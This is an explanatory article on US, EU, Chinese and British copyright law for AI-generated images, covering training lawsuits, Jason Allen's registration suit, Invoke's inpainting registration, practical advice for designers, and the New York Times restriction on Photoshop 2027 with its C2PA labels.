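Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026) expected a ruling in the Westlaw appeal before the end of the year. Ross did not build a generator, so even a clear decision may offer little guidance on image models. In the OpenAI cases, publishers who assert rights in 10.8 million works are waiting for Judge Sidney Stein to rule on summary judgment. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI has quoted 20 briefs supporting fair use, including one from the US government, and that several of them attack market dilution. The government's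 support for a developer's fair use defence comes a year and a half after the Copyright Office gave rightsholders some of their best arguments. Law360's *IP Notebook* still describes the dilution theory as "unsettled".

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the *Bartz* case is a poor guide to what illustrators might receive. The plaintiffs' strongest point was that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, whereas LAION's links mostly lead to pictures that anyone could view on the open web. The artists may argue that downloading those pictures was also unlawful, but it would look less serious to a judge.

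Chhabria's reasoning makes the expert evidence in *Andersen* important. Both sides' opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. Artists who want to avoid the result in *Kadrey* will need figures for prices, commissions and sales before and after image generators arrived, and a way to separate the models' effect from other causes. Studies of this kind exist for freelance job platforms. A class action makes the task harder because class members are supposed to share the same questions, and a model that ruins the market for backgrounds may hardly affect a painter of book covers.

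### Suing over the picture instead of the model

An artist can sue over a particular generated image rather than over training. Whether training is fair use then hardly matters, but the artist has to show that the image is substantially similar to one of their own works.

A freelance artist who made artwork for books by the American thriller and romance novelist Sandra Brown sued the publisher Hachette Book Group, claiming that it had used AI to make new covers that were derivative works of his art. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claims in July 2026 because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The "For Now" in the headline suggests that he may be able to try again.

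The use of AI doesn't make a claim like this easier to win. If a publisher asks for "something like the last cover" and the new one shares only its mood and genre, the first illustrator has no claim, whether a person or a generator made the new cover. An artist who could prove that a client had uploaded the old artwork as a reference picture would have another argument, since the upload itself makes a copy. Artists could rarely prove this, because the upload happens on the client's computer.

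EVOX Productions, an automotive photography company, sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt in 2026 for allegedly training image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. In October the three companies asked the court to dismiss the claims. They argued that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the generated pictures share only a photographic "look" with EVOX's, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The argument about lateness should worry illustrators, because American copyright owners generally have three years to sue and Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022.

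The studios suing Midjourney, including Disney and Warner Bros., have a stronger case on similarity. Copyright protects a distinctive character as well as individual drawings of it, so a generated picture of a famous cartoon figure can infringe even in a new pose. Illustrators with a recognisable character have some of the same advantage, but those whose clients hire them for their style do not, so the lawsuits over training matter much more to them.

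### Opting out in the EU

Illustrators who want to opt out of commercial training under EU law generally need a machine-readable notice, usually a line in robots.txt, the file that lists which pages web crawlers should skip. A notice in ordinary language may not be enough. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg over a picture from a stock site whose terms prohibited automated downloads. In December 2025 the appeal court ruled against him, partly because software could not have read that notice reliably when LAION made its copy in 2021. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has also required makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting machine-readable notices, wherever they do the training. An illustrator can put a notice on a personal portfolio site but cannot control the settings of a client's website or a fan's blog that shows the same picture.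 A notice posted today also does not affect existing models.

The EU's mining exception covers the copying needed for mining, not the model's output. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, but if they agree, an illustrator who never opted out of training could still object to a generated picture that reproduces their work.

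## Jason Allen's attempt to register a prompted picture

Designers also need to know who owns the pictures a model generates, which is a separate question from those in the lawsuits over training. Jason Allen, an artist in Colorado, has been trying since 2022 to register the copyright in a picture he made mostly by writing prompts. His suit against the US Copyright Office is the main American test of whether writing prompts can make someone the author of a picture.

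The picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, shows women in long dresses on an opera stage in front of a large round window. In 2022 it became the first AI-generated image to win the Colorado State Fair's fine art competition. Allen applied to register it that September without mentioning AI, but the Copyright Office had seen the news coverage and asked how he had made it.

### The layers of the picture

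Allen (2024), in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, says he first imagined women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera in a grand theatre. He described the scene to Midjourney, which produced four pictures in about a minute. He checked which instructions had worked, reworded the prompt and tried again, 624 times in all. He calculates that this took 114.4 hours, allowing one minute for each run and ten minutes to review it.

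Allen then chose one of the four pictures in a set and worked on it with other software. The Office treated each layer differently, as its Review Board explained in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023):

| Layer | What Allen did | The Office's view |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney picture | Wrote the prompts, adjusted settings, chose one result | Not his authorship, so he must exclude it |
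| Photoshop edits | Erased a crack in the floor, a misshapen tower and two dark marks, refilled those areas, and used brushes, blur and sharpening | Enough to register (June 2023); left open (September 2023) |
| Enlargement with Gigapixel AI | Raised the size and resolution | Not authorship, which Allen conceded |

Allen's Photoshop edits are the part of his process closest to designers' daily work, and the part the Office was least sure about. In June 2023 it accepted that the edits contained enough original human work. Three months later the Board said it lacked the information to decide. It noted that Allen had refilled the erased areas with content-aware tools, which need little or no input from the user, and took this as a sign that those areas had no human author. The same reasoning would apply to Generative Fill when the user leaves the prompt empty. Given the Office's view of prompts,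 a short one probably wouldn't do much to support the user's claim to authorship either.

The U.S. Copyright Office offered to register Allen's own contribution if he excluded the rest. He declined, and the Office refused his application in December 2022, June 2023 and September 2023. The Office says in its court brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), that he "likely could have successfully registered the Work" on those terms.

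The offer understandably didn't appeal to Allen. A registration limited to his edits would cover the repaired floor and sky, but anyone could still use the women, the stage and the window. He might have a small claim against someone who copied the finished picture, since the copy would include his edits, but he would have none against someone who copied the unedited Midjourney picture, which the Office printed in its decision.

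Allen says the refusal has already cost him sales. The complaint mentions an unauthorised reproduction for sale on Etsy and an Australian, Adrian Elton, who used the whole picture in a work of his own. Elton wrote on Facebook that "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred".

### The human authorship rule

Well before image generators existed, courts inferred from the US Copyright Act as a whole that an author must be human, although the Act contains no explicit sentence requiring it. Federal appeal courts have refused to treat a monkey, the forces of nature in a wildflower garden or a divine spirit as an author.

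Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named a program, which he called the Creativity Machine, as its author. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against him in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It reasoned that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are people, because copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to an author's widow or children, and an application must state the author's nationality or domicile.

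The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Mills, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, 2026). That left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The law firm Faegre Drinker regards it as settled that an AI system can't be the author (*Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?*, 2026). Munck Wilson, another law firm, notes that the case left open when a person who contributed to a generated work can claim it (*Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*).

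Allen's suit falls into this gap. He accepts that Thaler deserved to lose, because Thaler said the machine had worked on its own. Allen names himself as the author and calls Midjourney his tool.

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current generators enough control to make them authors of the output. People can still own the copyright in what they add themselves, such as a drawing they upload that remains visible in the result, or creative changes they make afterwards. Using AI as an aid does not remove copyright from the rest of their work. By then the Office had registered hundreds of works containing generated material, and some registrations covered a person's selection and arrangement of that material.

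### Allen's argument and the camera

Allen first argues that copyright requires little creativity. In *Feist* (1991), a dispute about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that even a slight amount is enough. He also argues that using a program can't disqualify a picture, because the Copyright Act protects works made "with the aid of a machine or device".

Allen then turns to *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). A lithographic company had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait photograph of Oscar Wilde and denied that a photograph could have an author. The Supreme Court held that Sarony was the author because he had given visible form to his own mental conception by posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, and arranging the light and shade. Allen says that he is likewise the author of his picture because he gave visible form to an image in his mind, using Midjourney instead of a camera.

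The Copyright Office disputes only the last step of this argument. It agrees that authors may use machines, and it never said that the picture lacked creativity. The case depends on whether Allen's prompts or Midjourney gave the picture its visible form.

Allen defends his claim to authorship by comparing himself to a film director who asks a cameraman for repeated takes, and to a photographer who takes hundreds of pictures and keeps one. In his complaint, he gives the record for a scene with dialogue as 148 takes. To the objection that Midjourney's results are partly random, he replies that Jackson Pollock's drip paintings are also protected. In his August 2025 motion, summarised in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he argues that unforeseen results have always been part of creative work.

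The comparison with photography is strong partly because courts have readily treated photographers as authors. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a 1921 case in which Judge Learned Hand held that even the simplest photograph shows its author's personal influence. It therefore seems odd that a careless phone snapshot would have an author but a picture that took 114 hours of prompting would not.

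Allen also disputes how the Office reads its test. Since 1965 the Office has asked whether a machine "conceived and executed" the traditional elements of authorship. Allen says a work fails this test only if the machine did both, and that he did the conceiving. The Office answers that an author has to do both. The wording doesn't settle a case in which a person conceives and a machine executes. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, in *Jason Allen v. Shira Perlmutter complaint* (2024), objected that no federal court had used the phrase "traditional elements of authorship". The Office says the phrase restates what the Supreme Court held in *Sarony*.

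### The government's reply

In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office argues that prompts convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and that Midjourney supplied the expression. Its examples come from Midjourney's documentation and an earlier registration. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in form, shade and eye colour. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four bunnies, several with high ears and one with an ear missing. Midjourney warned users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

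The Office compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several versions before accepting one, but does not become the painter by doing so. Courts have likewise denied authorship to clients who told programmers what software should do or gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan.

The Office concedes that people can be authors without doing the physical work. In *Andrien*, a man had a printing firm combine several maps under his detailed direction, and an appeal court held that he could be the author because the printer had only transcribed what he wanted. This seems a better guide to Allen's case than the comparison with a camera, because the court looked at how much the other party had to invent, and Midjourney had to invent a great deal.

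The same reasoning answers the argument from *Sarony*, since photographers own only what reflects their decisions, such as pose, background and lighting. When the Office asked about the picture in 2022, Allen did not claim to have specified the number of figures, the colours of particular dresses or where the light came from. He described his prompts in general terms and refused to disclose them, later arguing that disclosure would be like explaining a magic trick. The complaint is more specific about the helmets and the window, but the court normally considers only the material the Office had. Withholding the prompts has therefore probably hurt his case, since they were the best evidence of what he had decided.

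The two sides also read the 624 attempts differently. Allen says they show that he was aiming for a particular image. The Office says they show that he couldn't control the result, and it adds that effort earns no copyright, as the Supreme Court held in *Feist*. Both seem partly right. If Allen kept going until the picture matched what he had imagined, he contributed to the features he had imagined. But nobody imagines every face and every fold of cloth, and for those he accepted what Midjourney gave him. He would then have some claim to the broad scene, which is close to an idea, but hardly any to the details, which are the expression.

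The Copyright Office argues that when one prompt yields pictures with different subjects, compositions and lighting, the person who wrote it can't be the one who turned the idea into a picture. This is narrower than saying that randomness bars copyright, as Allen suggests the Office does. Allen relies on a 1951 ruling about engravings, in which a court suggested that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting slip as his own. The Office replies that the engraver would still have made the mark himself. Allen concedes that picking one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

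The comparison with a commission is imperfect because a collector who hires a painter can buy the copyright from the painter, who is the author. Nobody is the author of a picture that Midjourney made, so Allen has no one to buy a copyright from, a situation he calls a "void of ownership". The Office answers that Congress never guaranteed that every picture would have an owner. That is a sufficient legal reply, but it doesn't help a designer whose client expects exclusive rights.

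The Office says in a footnote to its brief that the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that can edit a picture step by step from plain-English instructions. Nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one, and each time he could only accept or reject the entire image. A designer who uses Photoshop's Prompt to edit can move the window, keep everything else, and then change the colour of one dress. She makes more of the decisions that counted in *Sarony*, so a victory for the Office over Allen wouldn't necessarily defeat her claim.

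### Disclosing generated material

The Office refused Allen's application because he wouldn't disclaim the generated part. Applicants must exclude material they can't claim if it is more than trivial ("de minimis"). The rule also covers public-domain text and other people's pictures. The Office applied it to AI in guidance published in March 2023, after Allen had applied but before it finally refused him.

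The duty to disclose AI-generated material is light. The applicant fills in a field called "Limitation of Claim" with a phrase such as "background generated by artificial intelligence". Allen had objected that listing every tool and its share of the work would be a burden, but the Office asks for neither. In his complaint, he also objects more broadly, asking whether novelists would now have to disclose conversations they had overheard.

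The Office hasn't said exactly what counts as "trivial", and its Review Board expects closer cases than Allen's. A retoucher who replaces a lamp post with a patch of pavement probably doesn't have to disclose it. The designer of the olive oil banner, in which a model filled 68 per cent of the width, would have to. Many ordinary jobs fall between the two, such as putting a new sky behind a photographed house. For these, disclosing is the safer choice, and it takes only one line.

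A registration certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true, so an omission from the application can matter years later. Kristina Kashtanova registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* without saying that Midjourney had made its images. When the Copyright Office found out, it replaced the registration with a narrower one. A court can also invalidate a registration if the owner knowingly failed to disclose material that should have been excluded from the claim.

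The Copyright Office relies on applicants to disclose AI-generated material. It learned about Allen's methods because his picture was famous, and it examines about half a million applications a year. An illustrator who doesn't disclose a generated background will usually get a certificate that doesn't exclude it. But if she sues someone for infringement, the other side's lawyers can ask for her layered files, which may show that the background was generated.

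### Waiting for a ruling

In August 2025, Allen asked the court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial, and the government did the same on 16 January 2026. The law firm McBrayer said briefing was complete and expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind Thaler's test cases, lists nothing on its page about the case after a filing of 16 January. Faegre Drinker described the case as pending in late May, and no ruling seems to have been reported since.

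Allen's first lawyer asked to withdraw from the suit in April 2025 because Allen hadn't been able to pay all his bills, and the judge refused, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Days later Allen hired the lawyer who also represents Thaler. 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist* reported that Allen has meanwhile planned to sell oil-print reproductions of the picture. He can do that without a copyright, but he would need one to stop others from doing the same.

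Even if Allen wins, he might not get a registration straight away. The government argues that the court can only send the application back to the Office. The judge also has to decide how far to defer to the Office. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges interpret statutes for themselves, but they still largely accept an agency's findings of fact if the record supports them. How Midjourney worked in 2022 looks like a question of fact, but the meaning of "author" is a question of law, so Allen's best chance is to persuade the judge that the Office got the law wrong.

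### China and the United Kingdom

Chinese courts have been more willing to accept prompts as authorship. *Li v. Liu*, decided by the Beijing Internet Court in November 2023, concerned a picture of a young woman that Li had generated with Stable Diffusion and Liu had used to illustrate a poem online. The court found that Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted them after seeing early results, and that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgement. It held that he owned the copyright and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

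The American Office would probably have considered Li's prompts to be ideas. The Beijing court instead treated the model as a tool and asked whether the process as a whole showed the user's choices. But Chinese claimants have to prove those choices, so Allen would have had to hand over his prompts in China too. In 2025, for example, a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to generated pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because she couldn't show how she had arrived at them.

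Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author of a computer-generated work that has no human author. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, instead of the author's life plus 70 years.

In principle, this rule would give a picture like Allen's an owner. But the Act doesn't specify whether the person who types the prompt or the company that built the model makes the arrangements. It is also unclear how a work without a human author can be original, since British courts now look for the author's own intellectual creation. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation in which one option was to abolish the rule. Parliament doesn't appear to have repealed it.

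## The registration of A Single Piece of American Cheese

On 30 January 2025, while Allen's suit was pending, the Copyright Office registered a picture made entirely of AI-generated parts. *A Single Piece of American Cheese* shows a face of coloured glass with a third eye, spaghetti for hair and a slice of cheese melting on its head. Kent Keirsey made it with inpainting, the technique behind generative fill. He is the chief executive of Invoke, which sells image-generation software to professional studios. The Office had refused to register the picture five months earlier.

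### Ten minutes of inpainting

Keirsey began with a prompt, as Allen had. He asked for fractured glass with faces in the facets and "spaghetti noodle hair", and the program generated three pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. He put one on a digital canvas, enlarged it, and regenerated parts of it one at a time. Invoke says he did this more than 35 times in ten minutes, according to the Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025). Some edits refined what was already there, while others added the third eye, the cheese, an upper body and internal organs.

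Invoke said it wanted to find the "floor", the least human work that the Copyright Office would accept, rather than make a masterpiece.

The Copyright Office refused the first application in August 2024, saying the picture lacked "the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration* (2025). Invoke then sent a timelapse video and an explanation of what Keirsey had done. Invoke's program also records the models and settings used and stores every accepted region as a separate layer.

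The picture was the same in August and in January, so the new evidence must have made the difference. The copyright scholar William Patry, who found the changes to the picture slight, also thinks that Invoke succeeded because it could demonstrate Keirsey's choices. Allen, by contrast, had declined to show the Office his prompts. Photoshop automatically keeps a partial record of a designer's choices, because Generative Fill puts each result on its own layer, but the designer loses that record by merging the layers.

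### What the registration covers

Invoke claimed only "the selection, coordination, and arrangement of the inpainted components" of the picture. Invoke (2025) says it did not claim the individual generated segments.

A paper collage works the same way. Suppose someone cuts figures out of magazines so old that their copyright has expired, and glues them onto a board. She has no copyright in the figures, and anyone else may cut the same ones out of another copy of the magazine. But she chose and arranged them, so nobody may reproduce her board without permission. Likewise, anyone may use the cheese from Keirsey's picture, but copying the whole picture would infringe. Invoke owns the copyright as Keirsey's employer.

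The registration was an administrative decision that doesn't bind any court, so Invoke overstated it by announcing it as a "landmark ruling". PetaPixel's headline, *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025), overstated it further, because the Office had already registered a single picture containing generated material in March 2023. Invoke's picture was new in that a model had generated every part of it.

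The Office had accepted a similar claim for *Zarya of the Dawn*, Kristina Kashtanova's comic book with Midjourney images. It registered the comic on 15 September 2022, the day it received the application, and later learned about Midjourney from her social media posts, according to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?*. The narrower registration of February 2023 covers the text, which Kashtanova wrote herself, and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and the "artwork generated by artificial intelligence", according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”*. The images themselves are not protected.

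In *Zarya*, Kashtanova arranged whole pictures and text across the pages of a book. Keirsey arranged regions inside one picture, which is much closer to what a designer does with generative fill.

Kashtanova had also edited some of the images by hand. Mello and Esquenet (2023) explain that the Office considered a change to the heroine's lips too minor to count as authorship. Another image had more substantial Photoshop edits, including ageing a face. The Office accepted that such edits could be human authorship, but it couldn't tell which parts came from Photoshop and which from Midjourney. A record like Invoke's might have given Kashtanova a claim to that image.

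### Choosing which region to regenerate

The Copyright Office published its report on copyright in AI output the day before it registered Invoke's picture. In the report, the Office rejected prompts alone as a basis for copyright and also discussed tools that let a user select part of an image and generate it again. Its example is a Midjourney picture of a trail through a meadow. The user draws around part of the scene and replaces the trail with a stream.

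The Copyright Office wrote that such tools can let the user "control the selection and placement of individual creative elements" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). The Office decides case by case whether the changes show enough originality, and if they do, the output "should be copyrightable". Arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough, according to the law firm Sidley (2025).

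Having more elements doesn't guarantee registration either. In a letter about a lettering design, the U.S. Copyright Office (2021) explained that a "mere simplistic arrangement" of unprotected elements lacks the necessary creativity. It cited a court decision against a design made of two letter Cs that mirror each other.

The law professor Edward Lee, who runs the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, welcomed the report's approach to these tools but called the distinction between prompts and inpainting false. People who inpaint also write prompts, and he thinks the test should be whether they made a minimally creative selection or arrangement by any means. He has a point, since Keirsey did not draw the cheese himself, just as Allen did not draw the opera singers.

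But inpainting gives the user a kind of control that Allen didn't have. Suppose a designer fills twelve regions of a poster and gets three variations for each. Those 36 pieces can be combined into 3^12, or 531,441, different posters. Allen's 624 attempts gave him about 2,500 complete pictures, each of which he could take or reject. Accepted pieces stay in place, so the designer can also judge each new piece against them. This is a good reason to treat her as the author of the combination, though not of any individual piece.

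### Four jobs

In each of the four hypothetical jobs below, a freelance designer took the photograph or drew the illustration herself, and the client wants all rights in the United States.

| Job | What the designer probably owns | What a competitor could copy | What to tell the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a lamp post from a photograph | The photograph | At most, a patch of pavement | You can have all the rights that matter |
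| Extending the sky of a photograph | The photograph, but not the new sky | The new sky | You can have the photograph, but nobody owns the added strip |
| Replacing half of an illustration | The half she drew | The generated half | You can stop others from using only the drawn half |
| Building a poster from twelve fills | The choice and arrangement of the parts | Any single part, or the idea in a new layout | You can stop copies of the poster, but not reuse of its parts |

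A lamp post 100 pixels wide and 2,000 tall takes up 0.8 per cent of a photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels. Commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that removing unwanted objects is a long-standing use of computer tools and should not affect copyright. The Office agreed that using such tools to assist human expression doesn't limit protection. If somebody else took the photograph, though, the retoucher probably owns nothing, and the client has to get the rights from the photographer.

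If a designer uses generative fill to add sky to a photograph 3,000 pixels wide and 2,000 high until it is square, a third of the finished picture is generated. The lack of copyright in that sky matters little in practice, because anyone who copies the whole picture also copies the photograph. The Copyright Office treats a film with AI-generated effects in much the same way, since the film as a whole has copyright even if the effects don't.

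However, the designer should keep the original pixels visible. The Office refused to register *Suryast*, which Ankit Sahni made by having an AI program apply the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to his own photograph. According to the law firm Skadden (2025), the Office could not separate his photograph from the program's contribution. Sahni presumably still owns the original photograph. Some outside models in Photoshop return the entire image instead of only the selected area. A designer who uses one of them can keep the photograph and the generated material separate by hiding the generated layer wherever the photograph should show.

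Suppose an illustrator has drawn a market, and the client asks her to turn the right-hand half into a harbour. If she selects that half and types a prompt, she combines only two elements, her drawing and the generated harbour, so the arrangement probably gives her no additional copyright protection. A competitor could copy the harbour and print it on a mug. The risk is greater if the generated half contains a figure the client wants to use as a mascot, because others could use the same figure.

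The illustrator can strengthen her copyright claim by sketching the harbour first and giving the sketch to the model. Kashtanova did this with *Rose Enigma*, a picture of a masked face with roses, which the Office registered in March 2023. The registration covers the human drawing that is "clearly perceptible" in the result, including the outline of the mask and the placement of the leaves, and excludes the realistic lips and lighting that the model added. On the same basis, the illustrator would hold copyright in the shapes and positions of her boats, as long as they survive in the output, but not in the model's rendering of the water.

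She could also repaint the generated harbour by hand. She should save a copy of the image first, to avoid Kashtanova's problem of proving which changes were her own.

A designer making a jazz festival poster generates twelve instruments on a blank canvas and adds the festival's name and date. This example comes closest to Invoke's picture. She has a fair claim to copyright if she varies the instruments' sizes, overlaps them and leads the eye towards the date. If she puts them in four rows of three, the Office might call the arrangement simplistic. The lettering probably won't help her, because US copyright doesn't protect names and short phrases.

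She should also decide the layout herself rather than leave it to a function such as Generative Recompose, because layout is the one contribution that Invoke's registration protects.

### A client who wants all rights

Clients often ask a designer to transfer the copyright or to agree that the picture is a "work made for hire", which makes the client its legal author where the law allows it. Neither clause creates a copyright in a generated region. The designer has no copyright there to transfer, and the U.S. Copyright Office says an AI system can't produce a work made for hire because it can't enter into a contract.

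A designer who promises exclusive rights in every part of the poster is therefore promising something she can't deliver, and the client might hold her responsible if a competitor uses one of the trumpets. She can safely promise to transfer all the rights she has, and she can attach a list of the generated parts. The client also needs that list to fill in a registration form correctly. Manatt advises buyers to find out who or what made a work and which rights they will receive, and warns that unprotected images are harder to license.

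How much this matters depends on the job. A shop that needs a banner for a weekend sale loses little if someone else can use the background. A company that plans to print the same figure on its packaging for ten years should pay someone to draw it.

### Whether thin protection is worth having

Lawyers call a copyright of this kind "thin" because it stops only nearly identical copies. A commenter on ChatGPT Is Eating the World found it absurd that the Office protects the placement of the cheese on the head but not the cheese itself, when it would protect almost any slice of cheese that a person had painted, sketched or photographed.

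Another objection is that such a copyright gives little commercial protection. A competitor who likes the jazz poster can copy its best trumpet, or generate a similar poster in a few minutes, without infringing. Even fairly close copying may not infringe. In the lawsuit over Led Zeppelin's *Stairway to Heaven*, the US government argued in a brief published by the U.S. Copyright Office that an arrangement of a few standard musical elements gets at most a thin copyright, and that the band had not infringed it. Patry adds that few artists have the tools and lawyers that Invoke had.

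But near-identical copying is common and does real harm. Allen complained that someone was selling reproductions of his picture on Etsy, and a thin copyright would cover an exact reproduction of the jazz poster. If the designer registers early enough, she can also claim statutory damages and lawyers' fees, which make a small case affordable. Cost is less of an obstacle than Patry's remark suggests, since a designer with an ordinary layered file may already have much of the evidence she needs.

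Thin protection therefore seems useful for a finished poster or advertisement, because people mostly copy these whole. It seems nearly useless for a mascot or a set of icons, which people copy piece by piece. The objection also matters little for the lamp post and sky jobs, because the photograph keeps its full copyright.

The hardest dispute would involve a competitor who keeps nine of the twelve instruments in place, moves the other three and changes the background colour. The designer would argue that her arrangement is still recognisable, and the competitor that her thin copyright doesn't cover the altered version. No American court seems to have ruled on such a case for a picture made of generated parts, so a lawyer could only guess at her chances.

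## The New York Times bar on Photoshop 2027

The US Copyright Office relies on applicants to disclose which parts of a picture are AI-generated, and newspapers have relied on their photographers in much the same way. Since August 2026, however, Photoshop has automatically added a record of generative AI use to the files it exports. In November, The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use the newest version, Photoshop 2027, partly because of that record.

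### The instruction

*Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Meaghan Looram, who directs photography at the paper, and Josh Haner, a deputy in the photo department, sent the email. It told contributing photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027, meaning release 28.0.0 and every later update, on Times assignments. A photographer posted the email on Threads, and The Verge and PetaPixel reported it on 24 November. Graham James, a Times spokesperson, confirmed the email to both publications.

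Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes the two reasons given in the email. Some functions use generative AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", and they can leave metadata in the file that marks a photograph as AI-generated. The email didn't name these functions, and nobody has pointed to a Times photograph that Photoshop altered or mislabelled. The restriction is a precaution, which the Times described as temporary, and it doesn't cover a photographer's work for other clients.

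The Times said in 2025 that it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs, though it may make small colour corrections. Brinsa adds that it bans generative AI on news photographs and tells readers about any use of AI. A photographer can break these rules with a single click, so it matters a great deal whether the tool is recognisable as generative AI. In *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027* (2026), the photographer Marco Secchi writes that a picture editor should get a straight answer about what changed in a photograph, which is difficult when the software made a decision the photographer didn't know about.

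According to Januschewsky (2026) in *Photoshop 2027*, Adobe had not answered any press enquiries by 26 November. The restriction was still in place on 4 December.

Brinsa thinks the Times was right to base its rule on a version number, because a photographer on a deadline can check it in five seconds without knowing how any tool works. But both of the Times's reasons also apply to older versions. Since October 2024 the Remove tool has had three modes: generative AI on, generative AI off, and "Auto", in which Photoshop chooses the method for each area. CreativePro also describes a Remove tool that automatically combines processing on the user's computer with cloud AI. Adobe introduced its automatic labels in August, when Photoshop 2026 was the current version. Staying on Photoshop 2026 therefore gives a photographer fewer generative functions to use by accident, but it doesn't remove the risk.

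Adobe's Creative Cloud app deletes the old version of a program by default when it installs a new one, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). To keep the old version, photographers have to turn off "Remove older versions" in the settings for automatic updates. Those who have already updated can reinstall the older version from the same app.

### What Photoshop writes into a file

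The labels follow C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from and how people edited it. It takes its name from the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. For a photograph edited with Generative Fill, the process works roughly like this:

1. The photographer uses Generative Fill, one of the tools that Adobe calls "qualifying".
2. On export, Photoshop assembles a record. According to Adobe, it may include the program, the AI model, the date and time, an identifier, and whether generative AI made the whole picture or modified it.
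3. The software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the contents of the file, and adds it to the record. Changing even one pixel of the file would produce a different hash.
4. Adobe signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate in the file identifies Adobe as the signer.
5. Photoshop embeds the signed record in the file. The picture looks the same as before.
6. A website that receives the file can look for the record, check the signature, recalculate the hash and compare the two. It then decides whether to show its users anything.

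The signature makes it possible to detect tampering with the record. It doesn't authenticate the photograph, and the photographer doesn't sign anything in this process. Screenshots don't include the record, and neither do copies saved in file formats that can't store it.

Brinsa tested exporting files from Photoshop 2027. After one use of Generative Fill, every JPEG, PNG and WebP file carried the AI record. Only a BMP, an old format that few clients accept, lacked it. Photoshop displayed a warning only at export, after the edit was made.

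Brinsa had also set both of Photoshop's credential preferences to "None", which made no difference. Those preferences control a separate, optional record:

| | Automatic AI label | Optional Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| When Photoshop adds it | After any use of a qualifying generative tool | When the user has switched it on |
| What it contains | Program, model, time, identifier, and "generated" or "modified" | The editing history |
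| Whether the user can refuse it | No | Yes |

Both use the C2PA format, which helps explain why users confuse them. Until recently, users also had only the optional kind. PetaPixel's *Photoshop Now Automatically Removes All Those Pesky Distractions* (2024) reported that in October 2024 Photoshop recorded the use of its generative tools only if the user had enabled Content Credentials. When a user of Lightroom, Adobe's program for organising and developing photographs, complained that the AI label remained with Content Credentials off, a forum moderator replied that this was by design.

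It is less clear whether a photographer who changes their mind about a generative edit can avoid the label. Januschewsky reports that several people on Adobe's forum said the label stays even after they delete the generated layer. Brinsa found another user who said he could decline the record in Photoshop 27.8 after a generative removal. No Adobe employee had settled the matter in that discussion.

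A file can also be labelled because of material that someone else supplied. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, which covers the company's business applications, explains that a file made from several sources keeps the history of each one. If Photoshop works the same way, a retoucher who pastes a client's generated logo onto an untouched photograph could deliver a labelled file without having used a generative tool.

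### How websites read the label

Adobe adds no visible label, so what readers see depends on the website. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used such signals to label pictures "Made with AI", including photographs that people had only retouched. Photographers complained, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures it detected as edited with AI, but kept it visible on those it detected as wholly generated.

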